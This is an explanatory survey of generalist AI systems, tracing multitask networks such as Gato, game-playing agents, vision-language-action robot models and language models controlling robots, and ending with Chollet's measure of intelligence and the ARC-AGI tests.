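*One Model To Learn Them All* (Kaiser, Gomez and colleagues, 2017) describes an early attempt at Google to handle speech, images and text with one network. The network, MultiModel, learned eight tasks at once: recognising speech, classifying ImageNet photographs, writing captions, parsing the grammar of English sentences, and translating in four directions. Small separate networks converted sound, pictures and text into a shared format, which one large network then processed. A command such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree" at the start of each output specified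 the task.

They also trained the same design on single tasks, and compared how many output tokens each version got right:

| Task | Trained on all eight | Trained alone |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 66% | 67% |
| English to German | 72% | 71% |
| Recognising speech | 41% | 23% |
| Parsing | 98% | 97% |

Tasks with little data gained most from joint training. Adding ImageNet photographs to the training seemed to help even with grammar, as the share of perfectly parsed sentences rose from 11.7% to 12.7%. But the eight-task network had four times as many experts (sub-networks) as the single-task networks, so some of its advantage may have come from extra capacity. It also performed well below the best specialised systems, scoring 30.5 BLEU on English-to-French translation compared with their 40.5.

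### Everything as tokens

Gato, the DeepMind network from 2022 whose transfer tests came up earlier, took this much further. It had 1.2 billion weights and trained on 604 tasks, nearly all of them in games, simulations or robotics. Reed and colleagues turned every kind of data into one long sequence of tokens:

- **Text** became pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- **Button presses** became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. These overlap with the numbers for text, so the same number can mean part of a word in one sequence and a joystick direction in another.
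- **Joint positions and torques** (turning forces) vary continuously. Reed and colleagues squeezed them into the range from −1 to 1 where necessary, cut that range into 1,024 equal bins, and numbered the bins from 32,000. A torque of 0.3 falls in bin 665 and becomes token 32,665.
- **Pictures** became patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A small network turned each patch into a list of numbers that the main network could process like any other token.

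A moment in a game is then a run of screen patches, a separator and a token for the button pressed. Gato trained on such sequences much as a language model trains on text, with one change to the error:

L = −Σ m(l) · ln p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1})

Here m(l) is 1 if token l is text or an action, and 0 if it is a picture or a sensor reading. Gato therefore learned to predict text and actions, but not observations. Many newer agents learn both. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes these as two predictions from the same history, one of the next action and one of the next observation given an action. An agent that also predicts observations can learn from ordinary video, where nobody has recorded the actions that caused the movement.

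Gato produces each action one token at a time, and a program converts the tokens into a button press or a movement. The new observation then goes at the end of the sequence. Because many tasks look alike and use the same controls, the sequence normally starts with part of a successful demonstration, which identifies the task much as worked examples do for GPT-3.

Gato's context window held only 1,024 tokens. Recordings of its real robot averaged about 156 tokens per time step at 20 steps a second, so the window covered about a third of a second. In early trials, demonstrations of new environments did not noticeably improve its play. Gato was a generalist, but it had little competence at new tasks without further training.

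### What Gato could do, and who taught it

Reed and colleagues scored each control task from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for an expert. Gato passed 50%, a generous threshold, on more than 450 tasks. On a set of 45 simulated robot-arm tasks, it passed 50% on 44 and 80% on 35, but 90% on only three. It did better with a real robot arm, stacking blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as well as a system trained only for stacking. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or wrong.

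The experts were mostly specialist agents that DeepMind trained by reinforcement learning. DeepMind recorded their attempts and kept those that reached at least 80% of the expert's level. Gato learned by imitation, like the multi-game students of Rusu and Parisotto, so it relied on other systems to explore. Adding a new game to its training would have required a skilled player to imitate.

Imitation does not have to stop at the teacher's average level. Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network of 200 million weights on recordings of DQN agents playing 41 Atari games, including their clumsy early attempts. The network learned to predict the total reward that would follow as well as the next action. During play it first picked a total R, favouring high ones, and then an action that suited it:

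chance of picking R ∝ p(R | history) · exp(10x)

where x is R's position on a scale from the lowest possible total (0) to the highest (1). Suppose the network considers a total at 0.9 twenty times less likely than one at 0.5. The exponential favours the higher total by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, so the program picks it nearly three times as often. A total that has almost never followed such a position remains unlikely.

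This network averaged 126% of human level, while its training data averaged 101%. Separate specialists for each game still did better.

### When joint training helps and when it hurts

Gato reached average human level on 23 Atari games. Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same size on 51 Atari games and nothing else, and it reached human level on 44. The agents that generated the training data for the other seven games were below human level, so the Atari network reached human level on every game where its training data did.

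Gato's lower result on Atari was probably due to the games sharing its 1.2 billion weights with hundreds of other tasks. Too little training on the games is an unlikely explanation, because the training schedule implies that Gato went through its main set of Atari recordings about 40 times.

Gato's most striking success was with a robot arm. The stacking demonstrations in its original training all showed a red block being placed on a blue one. Reed and colleagues spent under three hours recording 500 demonstrations of a new task, stacking blue on green. After fine-tuning on these and some simulated examples, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts (0.5%).

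Pretraining clearly helped, but it's unclear whether the breadth of the pretraining data did. Gato had already trained on about 15,000 recordings of the same robot stacking blocks, and many more in simulation. A network pretrained only on stacking might have done just as well.

The four tasks held out of Gato's training give a better test, because Reed and colleagues varied the pretraining data. For swinging up a pole on a moving cart and for a simulated assembly job, pretraining on all the data beat pretraining on similar tasks alone, though only slightly for assembly. For gathering apples in a 3D world, pretraining on similar tasks alone brought the score close to the maximum, leaving little room for improvement from other data.

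Boxing, the fourth task, gained nothing from pretraining. Reed and colleagues suggest that it looks too different from the rest of the data, which included dozens of other Atari games. Actor-Mimic had the same trouble with Robotank.

Joint training seems most useful when a task has little data and resembles something the network already does. It hurts performance when many tasks share too few weights, or when features learned on other tasks are a bad starting point.

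Another way to limit the harm is to leave the old weights unchanged. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) joined a trained vision network to a trained language model with 70 billion weights and froze both. It inserted new layers between the language model's existing ones to bring in information from pictures, and multiplied each new layer's output by tanh(α), with α starting at 0. Since tanh(0) is 0, the combined network at first behaved exactly like the original language model, and pictures influenced its output only as training changed α.

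Given a few examples in the prompt, Flamingo could describe photographs and answer questions about videos. With 32 examples, it beat the best fine-tuned systems on six of 16 tests. On a standard set of questions about photographs, it scored 67.6%, against 80.2% for the best fine-tuned system. Flamingo produced only text, so its weights did not also have to produce button presses and torques, as Gato's did.

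### Whether a larger network would close the gap

Reed and colleagues thought a larger Gato might match the specialists. They had kept it small so that it could control a robot in real time. In tests with 79 million, 364 million and 1.2 billion weights, larger versions did consistently better after the same amount of training. Lee and colleagues found the same from 10 million to 200 million weights, and their larger networks also adapted better to five games they had not trained on. But networks trained with conservative Q-learning, another method they tried, adapted worse at larger sizes.

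Generalists improve with size in these results, but specialists might too, so it is unclear whether the gap between them is closing. Testing that would require repeating the comparison of generalist and specialist, 23 games against 44, with larger networks.

Research on other kinds of data comes closer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023) reports more than 250 experiments on text, speech, images, code and their combinations, with networks from 8 million to 30 billion weights. Different kinds of data competed in small networks and began to help each other in larger ones. As *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) explains, the formula behind this sets a fixed benefit C against competition that shrinks as the number of weights N and the amount of data D grow. In simplified form:

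change in error from joint training = −C + A/N^α + B/D^β

If C is 0.10 and the two competition terms add up to 0.25, joint training raises the error by 0.15. If growth reduces the terms' sum to 0.04, joint training lowers the error by 0.06. The competition barrier is the point where joint training switches from raising the error to lowering it.

This supports Reed and colleagues' prediction, but partly by assumption, because the formula guarantees that joint training eventually wins whenever C is positive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues instead that vision improves more slowly than language as networks grow, so interference can appear at larger sizes. Text may also help images more than images help text, so *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) fits a separate coefficient for each direction. None of this work covers joysticks or robot arms, where Gato's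 gap appeared.

### Playing unfamiliar games

Gato was trained from random initial weights, but later agents usually start from a model already trained on text and images. DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, December 2025) describes an agent made by fine-tuning Google's Gemini Flash-Lite on recordings of 3D games, most of which came from people rather than specialist agents. The agent receives the screen image and writes its keyboard and mouse commands as text, so it needs no special tokens for actions.

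Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of tasks in the training games and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. SIMA 2 came close to experienced human players on the same games.

The training also weakened some of its other abilities, even though the SIMA Team mixed in the kind of data Gemini was originally trained on to protect them. Compared with the untuned model, scores fell by 8% in programming, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science. The drop in science is substantial, though the SIMA Team calls the overall decline minor.

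The team tested SIMA 2 on unfamiliar games using the Viking survival game ASKA and a set of Minecraft tasks. SIMA 2 beat its predecessor by more than 10 percentage points on both, and completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories. On their first attempts, people new to these games completed about 32% of a sample of ASKA tasks and 19% of a sample of Minecraft tasks, and the team judged that SIMA 2 was approaching that level. ASKA is the cleaner test because it came out only in 2024, while Gemini was probably trained on the many Minecraft guides on the web.

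SIMA 2 could then improve at ASKA without human demonstrations. Gemini scored its attempts from 0 to 100, and SIMA 2 trained on the results. At first it passed fewer than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and by the end it passed all of them. By Gemini's scoring, its average score overtook that of experienced players.

General models no longer always need such training to play. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *GTAGym*, rebuilt pieces of missions from the crime game *Grand Theft Auto V* as 150 short tasks. Each model saw screenshots, read its goal from the first one, and replied with key presses and mouse movements. The best, GPT-6 Astra, completed 70.9%, compared with 89.8% for people. It always succeeded at walking to a destination, swimming, climbing and finding its way indoors, but did much worse in fast-moving situations:

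| Task | GPT-6 Astra | People |
|---|---|---|
| Following a target | 94.4% | 100% |
| Stopping a moving vehicle | 41.0% | 82.1% |
| Escaping pursuers | 25.0% | 81.3% |
| Flying | 8.3% | 45.8% |

The game paused while the models thought. When Chen and colleagues removed the pause for GPT-6.1 Sol, its success on the 3D tasks fell from 62.1% to 39.8%, and it failed every task that involved following, stopping or escaping someone. Slowness is only part of the problem. *GameWorld* (2026) describes a test of 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 games, also with pauses, and the survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that agents often make progress towards a goal without reaching it, even when the game is paused while they think.

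Chen and colleagues also found helpful and harmful transfer within a single game. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, on 50 walking routes. Its success rate rose from 54.2% to 72.9% on new walking routes and from 46.7% to 73.3% at climbing. Driving did not improve, and shooting fell from 73.6% to 68.1%. In the original game, its success rate on 100 tasks rose from 15% to 23%.

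A model can also play by writing programs instead of choosing every key press. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) gave four copies of a general-purpose coding agent one goal, to defeat the dragon at the end of the game. The agents succeeded after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. They divided up the work, shared notes on their mistakes, and located an underground stronghold by working out where two lines of flight crossed. They never saw the screen. An existing software library reported their surroundings as text and handled basic actions such as walking and digging, so they did not need the visual skill and quick reactions that the *Grand Theft Auto* tasks demand.

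## Robots controlled by general models

The Minecraft agents could use a software library for walking and digging, but a robot picking up a wet glass has to get the movement right. Researchers at the White House's 2016 workshops had said that a robot able to do all the routine cleaning in a house would be one sign that general AI might be approaching.

Such a robot would have to handle objects it had never seen, in houses it had never entered, using movements nobody had shown it. A model that controls many kinds of robot must also cope with different bodies. A model can handle one kind of novelty well and the others poorly, so saying that a robot "generalises" means little without specifying what was new.

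### How a vision-language-action model works

In *RT-2* (2023), Brohan, Brown and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a network that controls a robot from camera images and instructions, and coined the name "vision-language-action model" for this kind of network.

1. **Start from a model that already knows about pictures and words.** They used two existing models, PaLI-X and PaLM-E, which had trained on images and text from the web and could answer questions about a photograph.
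2. **Write movements as text.** Each action became eight numbers. The first signals whether the task is finished, the next three give the change in the hand's position, three more give its rotation, and the last sets the gripper. Apart from the first, each number is one of 256 equal bins.
3. **Train on robot demonstrations and web data together.** A demonstration became a question and answer. The question was a camera image with the words "what action should the robot take to", followed by the instruction, and the answer was the string of numbers.

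When someone asked for a drink, one version of RT-2 wrote that it planned to pick up a 7up can and then produced "1 143 129 123 145 114 115 127". If the bins run from the largest step in one direction (−m) to the largest in the other (m), bin b stands for

m · ((b + ½)/128 − 1)

so 143 means a step of about 12% of the maximum along the first axis, and 129 means almost no movement along the second. The robot makes the movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the model writes the next eight numbers.

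PaLI-X already had a token for every whole number up to 1,000, so it needed no new vocabulary to represent robot actions. PaLM-E lacked these number tokens, so Brohan and colleagues reassigned its 256 rarest tokens to actions. RT-2 added no new parts to the network and used the same weights to answer questions about photographs and to control the robot arm.

Writing out tokens one at a time is slow. The largest RT-2, with 55 billion weights, ran on Google's servers and produced only one to three actions a second. Many later models therefore use a continuous action head, an extra part of the network that outputs movements directly as decimal numbers. A common type is called flow matching. In training, a program takes a demonstrated movement a and some random noise z, and mixes them in a random proportion t:

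x = (1 − t) · z + t · a

The network takes x, t, the picture and the instruction as input, and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the movement. To act, the robot draws fresh noise and takes, for example, ten small steps in the predicted direction. If the noise is −0.7 and the right movement is 0.3, the network should predict 1.0 at each step, and ten steps of 0.1 each lead to 0.3. The same steps can be applied to all the joints at once, for about a second of movement.

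A simpler head that output a single best guess would have trouble when there are two good ways to act. If half the demonstrators reach round a bottle to the left and half to the right, the guess with the smallest average squared error is the average of the two paths, which runs into the bottle. Flow matching can produce either path, depending on the random starting point.

### Unfamiliar objects and instructions

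RT-2's robot data came from 13 robots that spent 17 months in an office kitchen. The data covered a few skills, such as picking things up, knocking them over and opening drawers. Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, a network of 35 million weights trained on the same robot data but without the web pretraining. In all, they ran about 6,000 trials on real robots.

| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (55 billion weights) |
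|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 92% | 91% |
| Unfamiliar objects, harder set | 43% | 62% |
| Unfamiliar backgrounds, harder set | 9% | 48% |
| Unfamiliar surroundings, harder set | 14% | 35% |
| Average over all unfamiliar conditions | 32% | 62% |

Knowledge from the web made no difference to familiar tasks but roughly doubled success on unfamiliar ones. Size alone did not explain the gain. RT-2 was more than a thousand times larger than RT-1, but a version with 5 billion weights and no pretraining succeeded only 9% of the time. With pretraining, the same network reached 42% after further training on robot data alone and 44% after further training on both robot and web data. Keeping the web data helped the largest network more, raising its average from 52% to 63%. Brohan and colleagues think the web data stopped the network from forgetting what it had learned about pictures.

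RT-2 and RT-1 then received instructions whose key words appeared nowhere in the robot data, such as "move apple to 3", with the number on a card, or "move coke can to taylor swift", with photographs on the table. RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time and RT-1 17%. RT-2 did best with symbols (82%) and poorly with arithmetic (25%), for example when the target was "the sum of two plus one".

The robot data already contained the movement needed for "move apple to 3", since the arm had often moved one object next to another. The web data helped RT-2 recognise the 3. Brohan and colleagues stated that the web data taught the robot no new motions. RT-2 did badly at wiping with a towel, folding one, and grasping things by the handle. In a separate set-up, a smaller version pushed objects around a table, having practised only on blocks. It moved to the correct object, a pen, but the pen rolled off the edge.

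RT-2's scores are now out of date, but the difference they showed between recognising objects and controlling movement is still useful for judging newer results. Naming and finding unfamiliar objects improved sharply first, because the web is full of pictures of objects but has hardly any recordings of the commands that move a robot's joints.

### Unfamiliar places

In a new house, the drawer handles and lighting are different, and the robot doesn't know where anything is kept. RT-2's success rate fell to 35% on an office desk after training in a kitchen, which shows how much a change of room could reduce performance.

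For *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, collected about 400 hours of demonstrations with wheeled, two-armed robots in about 100 homes. These made up 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training, and the rest came from other robots, other tasks and the web. The model first learned movements as tokens, and the company later added a flow-matching head. At each stage of a job, the model generated a short instruction, such as "pick up the plate", and then the movements to carry it out.

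The company then had the robots clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The chores included putting dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket. Performance improved with the number of training homes, and at about 100 homes it came close to that of a model trained on data from the test homes. For these chores, then, handling unfamiliar homes had become mainly a problem of collecting varied data. The chores themselves were familiar, however, and the robots still made mistakes with them.

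π0.5 has since fallen behind. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*, a news feed, lists its score on the public benchmark MolmoSpaces as 20.5%, against 30.8% for a version that the company Multiverse Computing had shrunk by 60%. Multiverse reported both figures itself.

By November 2026, general robot models were on working production lines. *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), describes a proof of concept at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order they were needed on the line. Gemini Robotics 2.5, DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model, controlled the arms and hands while a second model tracked the job's progress. The system succeeded 96% of the time.

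DeepMind did not disclose how many trials there were, how long each took or how fast the line was running. The number of trials matters because a 96% success rate could come from 24 successes in 25 attempts, which would fit a true rate anywhere from about 80% to over 99%, or from 960 in 1,000, which would narrow the range to about 95% to 97%. A factory is also easier than a home in one respect, because the bins and containers stay where the engineers put them. If the model needed extra training on these particular brackets, the result is better evidence that a general model can be turned into a good specialist than that a robot can start work anywhere.

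Figure, which makes humanoid robots, has reported on how its Helix 2.5 model performed in 30 homes. Homes are the better test of how a robot handles unfamiliar places, though here too the company was assessing its own product.

### Different bodies

Robots differ in number of joints, camera position and type of hand, so a command that closes one robot's gripper may do something quite different on another robot. Before 2023, most laboratories trained models on recordings from their own robots, and each had too few of them.

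For *Open X-Embodiment* (2023), 21 institutions pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot. The models used one format for every arm's commands, much like RT-2's, but the same numbers could produce different movements on different robots, so the network had to learn to tell from the images which arm it was moving.

Pooling helped most where data were scarce. For laboratories with small collections, a version of RT-1 trained on the pooled data had an average success rate about 50% higher than that of the laboratories' own methods. On larger collections, it did no better than an RT-1 trained on a single robot's data, probably because the network was too small to absorb so much data. A version of RT-2 with 55 billion weights did improve with pooled data on these larger collections.

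The most informative test used skills that appeared in another robot's recordings but not in those of the robot being tested. RT-2 scored 27.3%, and the version trained on the pooled data scored 75.8%. When the researchers left the other robot's recordings out of the training data, the score fell to 42.8%. Much of the gain therefore came from transfer between robots, which contradicts step 2 of the narrowness argument.

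Adapting a model to a new robot body still required new demonstrations, but fewer of them. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that DeepMind can adapt its smaller On-Device model to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples, even when the shape, sensors and number of joints are very different. Gato had needed more examples than that just to stack blocks of a different colour on a familiar robot. Parada, who leads DeepMind's robotics work, still calls transferring skills between robot bodies "incredibly difficult" in general, and the quick adaptation covers only robots with two arms.

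### New motions

If web data do not teach movements, a robot has to learn them from demonstrations or practice, and both are slow. RT-2's main web dataset had about a billion captioned pictures, after the worst 90% were filtered out. *Open X-Embodiment* had about a million robot recordings. The two numbers are not directly comparable because a recording contains many frames, but each recording takes up a robot's time and usually a person's, whereas the captioned pictures already existed.

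The range of movements has nevertheless grown a great deal since 2023. RT-2 moved one arm with a simple gripper and could not fold a towel. Gemini Robotics 2, which DeepMind released in July 2026, controls a whole humanoid. When asked to put a watering can into a green bin on the bottom shelf, the humanoid Apollo 2 walks to the table, picks up the can, carries it a few steps to the shelves and puts it in the bin. With five-fingered hands that have 22 joints each, it can tie knots and seal a ziplock bag. Parada concedes that it moves too slowly and that its hands are not yet as precise or as quick as a person's.

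Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, presents the November model as more dexterous and reliable. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, including serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and transferring liquid with a pipette. 凤凰网 reports that its success rate was 30% to 100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and that it worked 20% to 30% faster.

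These are impressive tasks for a single model, and several of them need the precise movements that RT-2 lacked. But the percentages are relative, so a 100% improvement could mean going from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, and only the second would make a robot useful. DeepMind also chose the tasks and the comparison model, and ran the tests in its own laboratory.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* goes further and claims that the July model can complete tasks "even if it hasn't been trained on them before". How much this shows depends on what was new about the task. Putting an unfamiliar toy in an unfamiliar box is a new task by most definitions, but the arm repeats movements it has made many times. Tying a knot for the first time, with no demonstration of anything similar, would be much stronger evidence. Of the four kinds of generality, generalizing to new tasks has the least evidence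 so far.

### Language models at the controls

All the systems described so far were trained on robot demonstrations. In 2026 researchers began to skip that step and connect general language models directly to robots. In *Claude plays robotics*, Anthropic's Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) had several language models control robots, including a simulated humanoid, a robotic arm and a real four-legged robot. They also varied the level of control, from direct motor commands to much more general instructions.

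How directly the model controls the robot's movements matters. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies*, Toropov (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a two-armed robot at Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations. When the model only chose from a list of ready-made movements, based on text descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easy test. When it used camera images to control the movements, it succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test of picking the right object, compared with 30% for conventional robot software. Each attempt cost about $5, and Toropov had to adjust the set-up because the model was slow to respond.

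The same model could also paint. An OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and its fifth attempt was remarkably good (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*).

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) is a broader test from an independent firm. It had language models control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts in different scenes. Its weights stayed fixed throughout, and it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then tested in ten new scenes with a different room, layout and lighting, and new task details, such as the melody to play or the sum to work out.

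| Model | Successes in 100 attempts | Score with credit for partial progress |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 61 | 71.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 43 | 57.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 41 | 53.7 |

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 30 attempts at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart brought by a conveyor. It succeeded in 31 of 70 attempts at the other seven tasks. Every model could walk the robot to a goal without knocking into packages. But across 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

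Piano keys and abacus beads stay in place and move in only one way, and much of the difficulty is working out which to press or slide. A shirt, by contrast, changes shape as soon as the robot lifts it. The results therefore fit the pattern seen in RT-2, where broad knowledge helped the robot decide what to do but helped much less with difficult handling. The test was also run in simulation, where floors and sleeves do not behave exactly like real ones.

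Even so, general language models now take the top two places on an index that combines several benchmarks, ahead of every model designed for robots. Playground, a firm that evaluates robot models, maintains the index and reported the ranking in *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). The leader's odds of beating π0, the predecessor of π0.5, have reached 104 to 1.

Playground describes this as a more than ninefold rise in relative capability in three months, after a 2.4-fold rise in the whole previous year. The ninefold figure measures odds. Odds of about 11 to 1 mean winning 92% of comparisons with π0, and odds of 104 to 1 mean winning 99%, a difference of about seven percentage points. An easier measure to interpret is the share of tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, that share rose from 25%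 to 43% in the same three months. This is fast progress, but the best system still falls short of 80% on more than half the tasks.

As OpenAI and Anthropic improved general-purpose models, scores at robot control also rose. This is evidence against the idea that each robot skill has to be built separately.

### Long jobs

Being right 80% of the time is not enough for housework, because one chore consists of many actions. Parada describes jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions. Suppose a job has 200 decisions, each with a 99% chance of going well, and a single mistake ruins it. The chance of finishing is then

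0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

The robot is much more likely to succeed if it can notice a mistake and try again. If it notices every mistake and gets one retry for each, also with a 99% chance of success, its overall chance of success rises to 98%. If it notices only nine mistakes in ten, that drops to about 80%.

DeepMind uses a separate model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, to watch the camera feed, plan the steps, pass instructions to the vision-language-action model, and check whether each step has worked. According to The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, it can also look things up on Google and direct a four-legged Spot robot to fetch a snack. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that the model finds the moment when an event happens with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of just under a second. That is quick enough to notice that a bag has not sealed, but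 probably too late to catch a falling glass, and the robot can't undo that mistake by trying again.

Time and money also limit long jobs. Playground found that robots were still slow, that the most capable systems cost the most to run, and that most tasks on real robots remained unsolved. It also projected that, at the pace since September, the top system could within a year complete 90% of the toughest tasks on one prominent test with real robots, taking minutes and costing roughly $12 per task. Three months is a short basis for a one-year projection, and much of the gain came with two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. But the forecast is specific enough to check, and the robots' developers did not set the benchmark themselves.

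## Skill versus the ability to learn new skills

General models now write software, play games and control robots, so not every AI system is limited to one task. But one argument that AI systems are narrow doesn't depend on how many tasks they perform. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made this argument in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill is little evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce as much of it as they like. They can build in knowledge, as Deep Blue's programmers did with their rules for judging chess positions, or supply unlimited practice, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns tasks that nobody has prepared it for.

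Brooks had warned against inferring human competence from a machine's performance, and Chollet explained why the inference works for people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with a general ability that they could have applied to many other things. A chess program needs no such ability, because its programmers used theirs to build it. Chollet concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. He accepted that skill is the right measure when people only want the task done.

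The argument applies to generalist models too. DeepMind's Gato needed demonstrations of the 604 tasks it trained on, so its breadth came from training data in much the same way as AlphaGo's skill did.

### Priors, experience and generalisation difficulty

Chollet's definition combines skill with three other quantities:

- **Priors** are what the system already knows about a task before it starts to learn it.
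- **Experience** is the information about the task that it takes in while learning.
- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the test goes beyond the training. It is high if the simplest method that works on the training examples would fail on the test.

In simplified form, the definition is

intelligence = average over tasks of [skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

Each of the three quantities is a fraction of the length of the shortest computer program that would perform the task well enough.

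Go shows how two learners of similar skill can differ in their ability to learn. AlphaGo's value network trained on positions from 30 million games. A professional who played ten games every day for 30 years would play about 110,000, roughly 1/270 as many. In an illustrative calculation, both have priors of 0.1 and a skill of 1. The professional has experience of 0.3 and faces a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, because many positions in a new game are unlike any in the old ones. AlphaGo has experience of 0.8 and a generalisation difficulty of only 0.1, because its training covered nearly everything. Dividing generalisation difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives the professional a score of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and AlphaGo a score of 0.1/0.9 ≈ 0.11.

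These numbers are invented. Nobody could calculate the real ones, because there is no general procedure for finding the shortest program that does a job, so the formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, also questions whether efficient learning is all we ordinarily mean by intelligence, though it accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. A scientist who learns slowly but eventually makes great discoveries would score poorly on Chollet's measure.

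### Puzzles with a few examples

Chollet's paper also introduced a set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle contains a few pairs of coloured grids, up to 30 by 30 cells in size. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Here is a miniature puzzle invented for illustration, with a number for each colour and 0 for an empty cell:

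```
Example 1          Example 2          Test
2 0 0     0 0 0    0 4 0     0 0 0    2 0 7     ? ? ?
0 0 0  →  0 0 0    0 0 0  →  0 4 0    0 0 0  →  ? ? ?
0 0 0     0 0 0    0 5 0     0 5 0    5 0 0     ? ? ?
0 0 0     2 0 0    0 0 0     0 0 0    0 0 0     ? ? ?
```

Several rules fit the first example. The grid might turn upside down, or the coloured cell might move to the bottom row. The second example rules out both, because the 4 stops just above the 5, and the 5 doesn't move. The simplest remaining rule is that coloured cells fall until something stops them and 5s stay where they are. So in the test, the 2 lands on the 5, and the 7 falls to the bottom right corner. Neither example contains a 7, so the solver has to assume it falls like the 2 and the 4.

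This format limits each quantity in Chollet's formula. A solver needs only priors that people have from early childhood, such as the idea that objects persist and can block each other. Its experience is limited to a few examples. Because every puzzle has its own rule, memorising old answers does not help.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but required several steps of reasoning. A harder version of the miniature puzzle above might also make each fallen cell change colour according to a key elsewhere in the grid. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve a puzzle from the first set and 300 seconds to solve one from the second. Chollet co-founded the foundation, which maintains the tests.

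### Why the third test uses games

The foundation stopped using static puzzles in ARC-AGI-3, which it launched in March 2026, for two reasons. It wanted to test whether a system could explore, choose a goal and plan, none of which a puzzle with worked examples requires. It also suspected that developers had, deliberately or not, trained their models on the puzzle format. Developers can have a model write and solve new puzzles, check the answers automatically, and train the model on its own successful reasoning. If a model had trained on millions of such puzzles, few test puzzles would be new to it.

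The foundation found a sign of this when it tested Google's Gemini 3. The prompt mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour each number stood for, but the model correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games on a 64 by 64 grid with 16 colours. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The first level is easy enough for the player to work out the basic idea, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games avoid letters, numbers and familiar symbols such as door keys, because a model might know their meaning from its training. They are turn-based, so slow reasoning isn't a disadvantage, unlike in *Grand Theft Auto*.

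To keep the games different from each other, the designers checked whether one program that solved two games could be less than half as long as two separate programs. If it could, the games were probably too similar. They published 25 games and kept 110 private, half for testing commercial models and half for a competition. The private games are harder and mostly work by different rules, so practice on the public ones should help less.

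The score for a level depends on how many actions the player used:

score = (h/a)²

where h is the number of actions a fairly good human tester needed and a is the number the AI used. If the person needed 10 actions and the AI 20, the AI scores 25%, and if it needed 100, it scores 1%. A score slightly above 100% is possible on one level but not for a whole game. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

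This makes low scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at launch, scored 0.5%. It would have scored about the same if it had finished only the first level of four of the 55 games at human pace, or if it had finished the first level of every game and the second level of nearly half of them with five times as many actions as a person. The foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is based on a different measure. It accepted a game if at least two of ten testers finished all the levels, so a typical tester would have scored well below 100%.

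### Scores on the first two tests

For years, larger language models made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said that scores had risen from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, though not on those in the test. Chollet still said that o3 had an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had not shown.

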